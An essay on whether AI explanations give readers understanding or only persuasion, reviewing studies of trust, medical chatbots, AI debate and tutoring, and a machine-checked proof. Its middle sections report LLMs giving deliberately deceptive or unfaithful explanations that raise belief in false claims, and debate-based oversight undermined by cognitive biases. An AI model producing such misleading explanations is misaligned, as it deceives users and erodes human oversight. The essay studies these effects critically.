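If the chatbot had correctly answered that penicillin would not help, the comparison with the orator would fail, even if the man just took its word. He would be more like Nora, and the chatbot more like her competent doctor. People disagree about whether a language model can know anything, but the man doesn't have to settle that. He needs an answer that would have been different if the facts about penicillin had been different.

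An explanation also may not describe how the system reached its answer. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, the model DeepSeek R1 answered science and mathematics problems, and another model, DeepSeek V3, then wrote arguments for R1's answers. R1 cannot have relied on arguments that V3 wrote afterwards. Yet readers found these arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83 per cent of the time, compared with 56.5 per cent for R1's own reasoning trace, the working that a model writes out before its final answer. Even the trace may be a poor guide, because research cited by Palod and colleagues found only a loose link between whether a trace is correct and whether the answer is.

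Readers can still learn from an explanation of this kind if the argument is sound and they can follow it. Geometry textbooks seldom describe how anyone discovered a proof, and Stella, the creationist teacher, taught evolution from evidence that had not persuaded her. The danger is that readers who can't follow the argument will treat it as a record of careful work, and trust the answer because of reasoning that may never have taken place.

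### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Experimenters can't directly observe whether a reader has gained knowledge, but they can record which answers the reader accepts. *Discrimination* is how much more often a reader accepts right answers than wrong ones. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, an AI answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and readers decide which answers to accept.

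| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Discrimination | Correct judgements (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 60 (75%) | 10 (50%) | 25 points | 70 |
| **Merely convincing explanation** | 76 (95%) | 18 (90%) | 5 points | 78 |
| **Teaching explanation** | 76 (95%) | 4 (20%) | 75 points | 92 |

The merely convincing explanations raise acceptance of right answers by 20 percentage points and of wrong answers by 40, so readers become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The teaching explanations lead readers to accept just as many right answers and to reject most of the wrong ones.

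The last column shows how many times readers accept a right answer or reject a wrong one. Merely convincing explanations raise this total from 70 to 78, even though readers have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The total rises because the AI is usually right and readers now agree with it more often. Readers who accepted every answer would score 80.

If the AI had been right on only 20 questions, and readers had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the merely convincing explanations would have cut the number of correct judgements from 55 to 27.

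High discrimination doesn't prove that readers have learnt the subject. They might notice that the AI's wrong answers tend to sound hesitant, and reject those without knowing any medicine. Low discrimination is stronger evidence that they haven't learnt it, since people who had learnt to check the answers would accept wrong ones much less often than right ones.

### What explanations do to confidence and acceptance

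Palod and colleagues credit Gagan Bansal and his co-authors with finding in 2021, before chatbots were widely used, that explanations made people agree more with an AI's recommendations whether or not the recommendations were correct.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate how likely an AI's answers were to be correct. Each person saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects or short trivia. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

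The discrimination score is how often a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers, which readers could not see, scored about 0.75 to 0.78. The models therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached the readers.

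In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest responses gave no reasons, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in answers without reasons, but the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Both scores may be low partly because the experimenters attached confident and hesitant wording to right and wrong answers alike, which would mislead anyone who paid attention to it.

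When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at responses whose wording matched the model's own confidence, they found that readers could better judge when to doubt the AI. But these readers apparently knew no more about the subject, since their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across all those questions, people agreed with the AI 82 per cent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33 per cent of cases and the AI had been right in 39 per cent.

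Palod and colleagues wanted readers who could follow an explanation but couldn't solve the problem themselves. They recruited high-school graduates and gave each of them eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI had answered four correctly and four incorrectly, and readers earned a small bonus for each correct judgement. Five groups of 25 people saw different kinds of explanation:

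| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| **Argument for the answer** | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| **Summary of the reasoning trace** | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| **Full reasoning trace** | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| **Arguments for and against** | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

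In Palod and colleagues' study, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones with every kind of explanation than with none, and the full reasoning trace helped as much as arguments on both sides. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments for and against genuinely improved this ability. Readers who saw arguments on both sides did accept the fewest wrong answers, which could matter more where a wrong answer would do serious harm.

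The experiment was also small. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so chance alone would typically move it by about 5 points. The difference in discrimination between seeing only the answer and seeing the full trace is about 15 points, and chance would typically produce a difference of about 10. The results are therefore weak evidence either way about whether the explanations helped.

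Readers judged answers less accurately when they found the reasoning trace helpful. They accepted 87 per cent of these answers and judged 56 per cent correctly, compared with 36 per cent accepted and 67 per cent judged correctly when they found the trace unhelpful.

Two other recent experiments also support the pessimistic view. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate. Fewer people outperformed the AI after reading persuasive explanations than after seeing its prediction alone or a neutral explanation. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) reports that people classifying news articles grew more confident after reading an AI's explanation, even when the AI's label was wrong.

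People may judge an AI's answers better when they can check its explanations against evidence. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment with eight claims, each accompanied by documents of evidence. Participants saw the AI's verdict, how certain it was and, in two of the three groups, an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives results from what appears to be the same experiment. People followed the AI much more often when it was correct than when it was wrong, and some caught its mistakes by comparing the explanation with the documents.

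That result can't be due to the explanations alone, because it also covers people who saw none. Participants said they had used the explanation in 55.5 per cent of cases where the AI was right and 48.1 per cent of cases where it was wrong. The difference is modest, so much of the result was probably due to something else, most likely the documents.

Having another AI do the checking doesn't necessarily help. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) examines 14 AI judges, systems that grade other systems' answers. When an answer came with a plausible explanation, the judges were about 11 percentage points less likely to reject it if it was right, and less likely by a similar amount if it was wrong. Explanations without any specific content instead made the judges slightly more likely to reject an answer.

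### Explanations written to mislead

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, studied deliberately wrong explanations. They asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then labelled each headline true or false, and people could revise their rating. About half of the participants saw only the label, and the rest also saw reasons generated with GPT-3, an early language model. Some of the labels and reasons were honest and others deceptive.

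Most of the harm came from the deceptive label, but adding an explanation increased it. The label alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and the explanation raised it by a further 0.32. For true headlines, the label lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues had not registered this comparison in advance, and it does not necessarily mean that deceptive explanations are more persuasive. If most people lean towards the truth about a headline before they see any feedback, an honest explanation mostly confirms what they already think, so they change their ratings less.

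Logically invalid explanations, whose reasons would not establish the conclusion even if they were true, were less effective at getting people to believe false headlines. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), an earlier version of the work by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, gives an example. A false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The AI's explanation was that the organisation had announced a national bus tour for a campaign with a different name, with a stop in Raleigh. A reader who knows nothing about the organisation can still notice that such a tour would be no evidence for the event.

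The earlier version also reports that people who called themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. This is consistent with Gorgias's admission that an orator will not be more persuasive than a doctor to people who know the subject, because people can call themselves knowledgeable without knowing much. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as the cause. But participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a convincing explanation may also have made them feel they knew the subject.

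One of the paper's examples seems to be wrong. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement, and its "honest" explanation is that the box has matte black paint. Its "deceptive" explanation is the correct one, that the box is bright orange so that people can see it after a crash. Unless the labels are a misprint, researchers who had checked each explanation for accuracy missed a false one. The results above come from headlines, so they don't depend on this example.

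AI systems can also persuade by making many claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) attributes much of AI's advantage over expert human persuaders to the number of checkable claims it makes. When the researchers restricted how much information the AI could deliver, it was no more persuasive than the humans. Human persuaders who made more claims were also more persuasive.

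Someone who cannot check any of a speaker's twenty claims may reasonably treat their number as a sign of expertise, since people who know little about a subject usually run out of things to say. The number is a less reliable sign when the claims come from a language model, which can produce twenty on any subject within seconds. It also doesn't show whether the claims are true. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study of political conversations, therefore measured the accuracy of the models' claims separately from their effect on people's attitudes.

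### Medical advice from chatbots

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, set up something like Gorgias's contest between the orator and the doctor. They took questions sent to doctors on an online health service, generated new answers with GPT-3, and asked four physicians to grade the accuracy of those answers. Then 96 members of the public read questions with answers from either source, without knowing which. They judged 81 per cent of the doctors' answers valid, compared with 95 per cent of the accurate AI answers and even 87 per cent of the inaccurate ones.

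The results do not show that an ignorant speaker beat the doctors. The difference between the doctors' answers and the inaccurate AI answers was not statistically significant. An answer also counted as inaccurate if most of the physicians graded it "maybe", so some of these answers may have been partly right. The doctors' answers were quick replies written for a website, and readers found them harder to understand. The readers were only imagining that they were patients, and might have been more careful about their own health.

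In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues found nearly the opposite problem. They gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student who suddenly develops a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions they suspected and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

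The chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases when given the full scenarios directly. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, which was worse than the control group. The chatbots alone chose the right next step 56.3 per cent of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2 per cent of the time, about the same as the control group.

In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out details that the chatbot needed. Small differences in wording could also change the chatbot's advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

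The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but people often left it out of their final answers. Of all the conditions the chatbots suggested, 34.0 per cent were correct, compared with 38.7 per cent of those that people finally listed, so people did only slightly better than if they had chosen at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

These chatbots resembled Gorgias's brother, the doctor whose patients refused treatment, more than Gorgias himself. But a doctor can question and examine patients, whereas these chatbots depended largely on what people chose to type. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) compares the missing step to taking a patient's history. It cites a classic study of 80 new patients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final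 diagnosis in 66 cases.

The models that Bean and colleagues used are now old, so the results may not hold for current ones. But *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 test on written cases in which a newer service, ChatGPT Health, gave advice that was not urgent enough in 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8 per cent of cases that needed only care at home. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports that in the same test, the system's advice on borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, if friends or relatives in the case played down the symptoms, even though they had no medical knowledge.

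### Two AIs before a human judge

When an AI explains its own answer, readers usually get only one side of the argument. Some researchers propose debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person who couldn't settle the question alone decides between them. They hope a false answer will be harder to defend against an equally able opponent. Aristotle similarly said that what is true and just is naturally easier to argue for.

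*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compares debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer. The claims were about COVID-19, and the human judges held either mainstream or sceptical views. Both groups judged more accurately after debates than after consultancy. Consultancy lowered accuracy most when the AI contradicted judges with mainstream views, from 65.5 to 52.6 per cent. These judges had more often been right to begin with, so an AI that disagreed with them would more often have been arguing for a false answer.

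Consultancy is a fairly easy baseline for debate to beat if the adviser argues for its side whether or not that side is true. Someone deciding how to use AI would also want to know whether debate is better than a single AI giving its best answer.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares consultancy with two forms of debate and with group discussions, some among people and others between one person and two AIs. Debate helped human judges correct their mistakes but did not help weaker AI models. The result for people is encouraging, though the experimenters planned for as few as 20 participants in each of ten groups. The result for AI models is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to use weaker AI judges to supervise more capable systems.

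Judges did worse at identifying the truth in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), where some debates exploited common errors of human judgement. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, and neither experience nor familiarity with the error protected them.

Whether a debate helps the judge probably depends on what the two sides end up disagreeing about. Suppose an AI offers a long proof that the judge could never have constructed. If its opponent objects that the fourth line divides by zero, the judge can check that line. But if the two AIs disagree about the results of a drug trial that the judge can't look up, another round of argument may only produce two more claims to choose between, leaving the judge no better off than an Athenian juror listening to two litigants.

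## How to tell whether an AI explanation has taught anything

Readers who accept an AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones may still have learnt nothing, because they judge the answers with the AI's words in front of them. To find out whether an explanation has taught them anything, a tester has to switch the AI off and see what they can do alone. Plato's accounts of knowledge suggest four tests: asking them for the reason, giving them a new case, planting an error, and arguing fluently for the opposite.

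### Four tests with the AI switched off

Suppose a chatbot gives a man the same explanation of penicillin and cell walls that Clara's doctor gave her. In the *Meno*, working out the reason turns true opinion into knowledge, so a tester could close the chatbot and ask the man why penicillin works. But he can pass from memory, repeating the sentence about cell walls with no more idea of what it means than Pritchard's boy had of how wiring starts a fire. The test is also unfair to people who know more than they can put into words, such as a nurse who recognises a dangerous rash but can't say what gives it away.

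A question about a new case is harder to answer from memory. Some pneumonia comes from *Mycoplasma*, a bacterium with no cell wall. If the tester tells the man this and asks whether penicillin would help, he can work out that it wouldn't, while someone who had only memorised "penicillin kills bacteria but not viruses" would get it wrong.

But some new cases are unfair. Penicillin doesn't cure athlete's foot, because fungal cell walls are made of a different material from bacterial ones. The chatbot never mentioned this, so the man could understand its explanation and still reasonably conclude that penicillin would work, since fungi have cell walls too. Guessing can also produce right answers to yes-or-no questions, with a 1 in 2 chance of getting one right but only a 1 in 32 chance of getting five right in a row.

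The tester can also show the man a mix of sound and flawed explanations. A flawed one might say that penicillin spares human cells because their walls are too thick, when human cells have no walls. Without the sound ones, a man who objects to everything would get full marks. If he objects to nine out of ten flawed explanations and eight out of ten sound ones, he is suspicious rather than well taught. People can also often see that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. Meno's slave could tell that a side of 3 was too long when he still had no idea which line to use.

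Socrates says that knowledge stays put, so the tester can finally argue against what the man has learnt. She might say that penicillin must cure colds, since most people who take it for a cold are better within a week. If he understood the explanation, he can reply that viruses have no cell walls to damage, and perhaps that most colds clear up in a week anyway. But a stubborn man will keep his opinion too, and a good doctor may give way to a very good speaker. Asking what is wrong with the argument is therefore more useful than counting who gives way. The tester should also challenge some of his false beliefs with sound objections, which he ought to accept.

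Someone who passes all four tests has probably learnt something. But whoever sets and marks the tests needs to know the subject, a difficulty Socrates raised in the *Charmides*. A non-expert alone with a chatbot can test himself on a new case, but he may have to ask the chatbot whether he got it right. On questions of justice, a tester can see whether people give reasons and answer objections, but will have more trouble judging whether their conclusions are right.

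People can feel that they understand and still fail all four tests, so the feeling does not count as a fifth. Meno's slave was sure of his first answer, which was wrong. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, readers who found an AI's reasoning helpful were worse at judging its answers.

### Learning with a chatbot and without one

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand high-school pupils took something close to the new-case test. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, it took place in about fifty mathematics classes at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, over four ninety-minute sessions. Some pupils practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which, according to the broadcaster KQED, gave hints without giving away the answer, and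 the rest practised without AI. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

| | Practice score, compared with pupils without AI | Exam score, compared with pupils without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT Base** | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| **GPT Tutor** | 127% higher | About the same |

These are relative changes. If pupils without AI had scored 40 out of 100 in both the practice and the exam, pupils with GPT Base would have scored about 59 in the practice and 33 in the exam, and pupils with GPT Tutor about 91 and 40.

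The practice scores measured what a pupil and an AI could do together, which is why such large gains could disappear when the AI was taken away. The fall in the exam is more worrying, because pupils with GPT Base did worse than pupils who had never had any help. The chatbot seems to have replaced work that would have taught them something, and Bastani and colleagues think that pupils used it as a "crutch". The pupils don't seem to have noticed, since Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, reports that those who used AI, even the high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning.

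An AI tutor at Harvard did better. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared it with physics classes in which students solved problems together and a lecturer gave them feedback. The 194 students studied surface tension one week and fluid flow the next. Half used the tutor for the first topic and went to class for the second, and the other half did the reverse. Students learnt more from the tutor, in less time. The median test score was 4.5 after the AI lessons and 3.5 after the classes, according to *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (2024), an earlier version of the paper.

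This is good evidence that people can learn from an AI, since the classes were a much tougher comparison than an ordinary lecture. But two lessons, with tests soon afterwards, can't show whether the knowledge lasts, and Harvard students may need less pushing than most students.

GPT Tutor and the Harvard tutor both made students do some of the reasoning. KQED reports that the Harvard tutor had instructions to encourage students to think and try a problem before it revealed the answer, which is roughly how Socrates treated Meno's slave. Kestin also gave the tutor the feedback notes he had planned to use in class, so it worked from material by someone who knew physics, much as Gorgias worked from his brother's prescriptions.

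Holding back the answer seems to prevent the harm that GPT Base did, but it doesn't guarantee a gain, because pupils with GPT Tutor only matched those who had practised alone. The two experiments are hard to compare, though, because the Harvard tutor replaced a whole lesson, while the Turkish pupils used theirs for practice. GPT Tutor's safeguards were also tested together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered.

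Research from 2026 mostly fits this picture. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* examines AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students. The AI was not allowed to give answers and had to focus on strategy and reflection. The study concludes that an AI restricted in this way can help students manage their own learning. This is only indirect evidence about understanding, since a student can plan their work well without understanding the subject.

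*Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026 on mathematics students, is less encouraging. FutureEd, which covers education research, describes it as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning.

Better models alone may not solve this. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 analysis that pools earlier studies, found no significant difference in learning between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, or between different companies' systems. The studies may have been unable to detect a difference, and both versions are now old. But if pupils do badly because they copy answers, a more accurate chatbot gives them even less reason to stop copying.

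People who read an AI's summary can also skip the work of finding sources and putting them together. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) think that this leaves them with shallower knowledge, even when the summary contains the same core facts as the web pages. They tested the idea in seven experiments with 10,462 people. In one, 1,501 evaluators read advice by people who had learned about a topic using either an AI or web search, but didn't know which the writers had used. According to the library news site infoDOCKET (2025), the evaluators rated the AI users' advice as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

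Asking people to write advice is a reasonable way to make them explain what they have learnt, but these ratings are a doubtful measure of their learning. If the evaluators knew no more about the topic than the writers did, they were judging how convincing the advice was, just as Gorgias's crowd would. The amount of detail in a piece of advice doesn't show whether it is right. A better test would give the writers a problem that neither the summary nor the web pages had covered.

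The AI users in these experiments also felt they had learnt less, as Melumad explains in an article for a general audience. This matched the evaluators' ratings, whereas the Turkish pupils were too optimistic. So the feeling of having learnt something is sometimes accurate, but people can't tell from the feeling alone when it is.

### A proof that convinces without teaching

Socrates' example of persuasion that teaches came from arithmetic, where a child can pair off pebbles and see why seven is odd. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some that are easy to describe, lie on a single line. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread among the other numbers.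 The proof is very different from the child's, since it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of established mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed four things:

1. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is correct.
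2. Alpöge's code compiles without errors.
3. The code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several independent programs accept the proof as valid.

Two of these programs come with proofs of their own, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

Only the first of the four depended on people who understood the mathematics, because experts had to check that the Lean statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Computers could do the rest. So people understand what Alpöge and Claude proved much better than why it is true.

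On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a shorter version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran checks on both versions and found no errors. At one line a second for eight hours a day, which is too fast for anyone to follow, a person would need about 590 days to read the original and less than three to read the short version.

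Rubinstein is also writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November it had reached 265 pages and still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it stated without fully proving. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge himself published no explanation in ordinary language and wrote that he couldn't produce anything readable anyway. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

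Socrates sorts persuasion by the state it leaves the hearer in, so the proof can teach one person and merely convince another. Someone who accepts the theorem because the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it is like Nora, who takes her doctor's word. Someone who runs the checking programs at home relies less on other people, but still doesn't learn why the theorem is true. McBurnett did this with proofs OpenAI had released earlier, and says he understood none of them. The Riemann proof has taught someone only if that person can follow its ideas. By late November it had merely convinced nearly everyone who accepted it.

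Merely convincing people with a proof that programs have checked is very different from what an orator does. A jury that believes whatever a speaker wants has neither understanding nor protection against falsehood. People who trust the checked proof also lack understanding, but they are extremely well protected, because the programs would have rejected a proof with a bad step. Few patients have such good grounds for believing what their doctors tell them. In the modern sense, then, mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, though by the standard of the *Meno* they have only a true opinion.

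The proof also shows why the four tests require the AI to be off. Anyone with a large enough computer can now find an error planted among the 17 million lines, because Lean will reject the faulty step. But if a fluent speaker claimed to have a counterexample, most people who accept the theorem could only answer that the checkers had passed the proof, which is an excellent reason to believe the theorem but doesn't explain why it is true.

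In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede say that mathematicians value proofs because a proof gives them reasons they can, in principle, check for themselves instead of taking someone's word. A machine can check a formal proof that nobody understands, so this benefit may be lost. "Empty" is too strong, though, because people now know whether the hypothesis is true, after wondering for more than 160 years.

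In September, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had already warned about answers without understanding. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), they accept that AI can solve major problems but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until they were fit for a textbook. They also point out that supervisors often set students problems to develop their skills. An AI that gives students the solution defeats that purpose, as GPT Base seems to have done for the Turkish pupils.

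Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but thinks the objections won't hold up over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points to the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He says a whole community of mathematicians may have to interpret an AI's proof too. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that mathematicians used to check everything for themselves. But people wrote the classification, and each part had at least one author who could explain it, whereas mathematicians have to work out the ideas in the Riemann proof after it has been produced.

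### Asking authors to explain themselves

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has applied the demand for a reason to its 2027 meeting by requiring every paper to have a video in which at least one author explains it. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers say that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. They worry about talks whose speakers can't answer basic questions. The two previous conferences received about 800 submissions each, while the public list *STOC 2027 Submissions* contains 1,665.

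The video should last about 20 to 30 minutes and cover the key ideas of the proof, the main difficulties and how the authors overcame them. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides, but one of them has to give the talk and appear on screen, according to STOC's instructions for authors. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

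The rule will probably catch authors who have hardly read their own papers, but it is weaker against those who have rehearsed. An author could memorise an AI-written script, as Athenian litigants memorised the speeches they had bought, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask about a new case. Socrates similarly complains in the *Phaedrus* that written speeches give the same answer whatever anyone asks them (275d). The reviewers know the subject, so they should be harder to impress than Gorgias's crowd. But a nervous researcher who understands the proof may still give a worse talk than a confident one who doesn't.

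### When a reliable answer is enough

People often don't need an AI to teach them anything, and nobody has time to understand everything they depend on. A traveller with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get there, and Nora's throat heals as fast as Clara's.

The same is true within mathematics. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers. Mathematicians could prove that it was always right only by assuming an extended form of the Riemann hypothesis. The release of 20 November proves that form, so a programmer can now rely on Miller's test without understanding any of the proof.

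A little teaching can make people worse off. Suppose an AI gets 990 out of 1,000 questions right. Someone who accepts every answer makes 10 mistakes. Someone who has learnt enough to catch half of the wrong answers, but who also rejects one right answer in a hundred, makes about 15 mistakes, accepting 5 wrong answers and rejecting about 10 right ones. The more reliable the AI is, the more a person has to know before overruling it improves their results.

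However, this calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. If the five errors he catches are fatal doses of a drug, and the ten right answers he rejects only lead him to phone a pharmacist, the teaching was well worth having. The calculation also assumes that he asked the right questions. Many of the people in the experiment by Bean and colleagues left out symptoms that the chatbot needed for good advice. Someone who understands why a sudden headache is more alarming than a gradual one will mention how quickly it began, and may get better advice from the same system.

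People who rely on answers without understanding them also need some way to find out whether the answers are reliable. Anyone can rerun the programs that check the Riemann proof, but nothing like Lean exists for a question about chest pain. To judge how far to trust a chatbot's answer, researchers have to compare its advice with what happened to patients or with what doctors would have recommended, and they need to know some medicine to do this properly.
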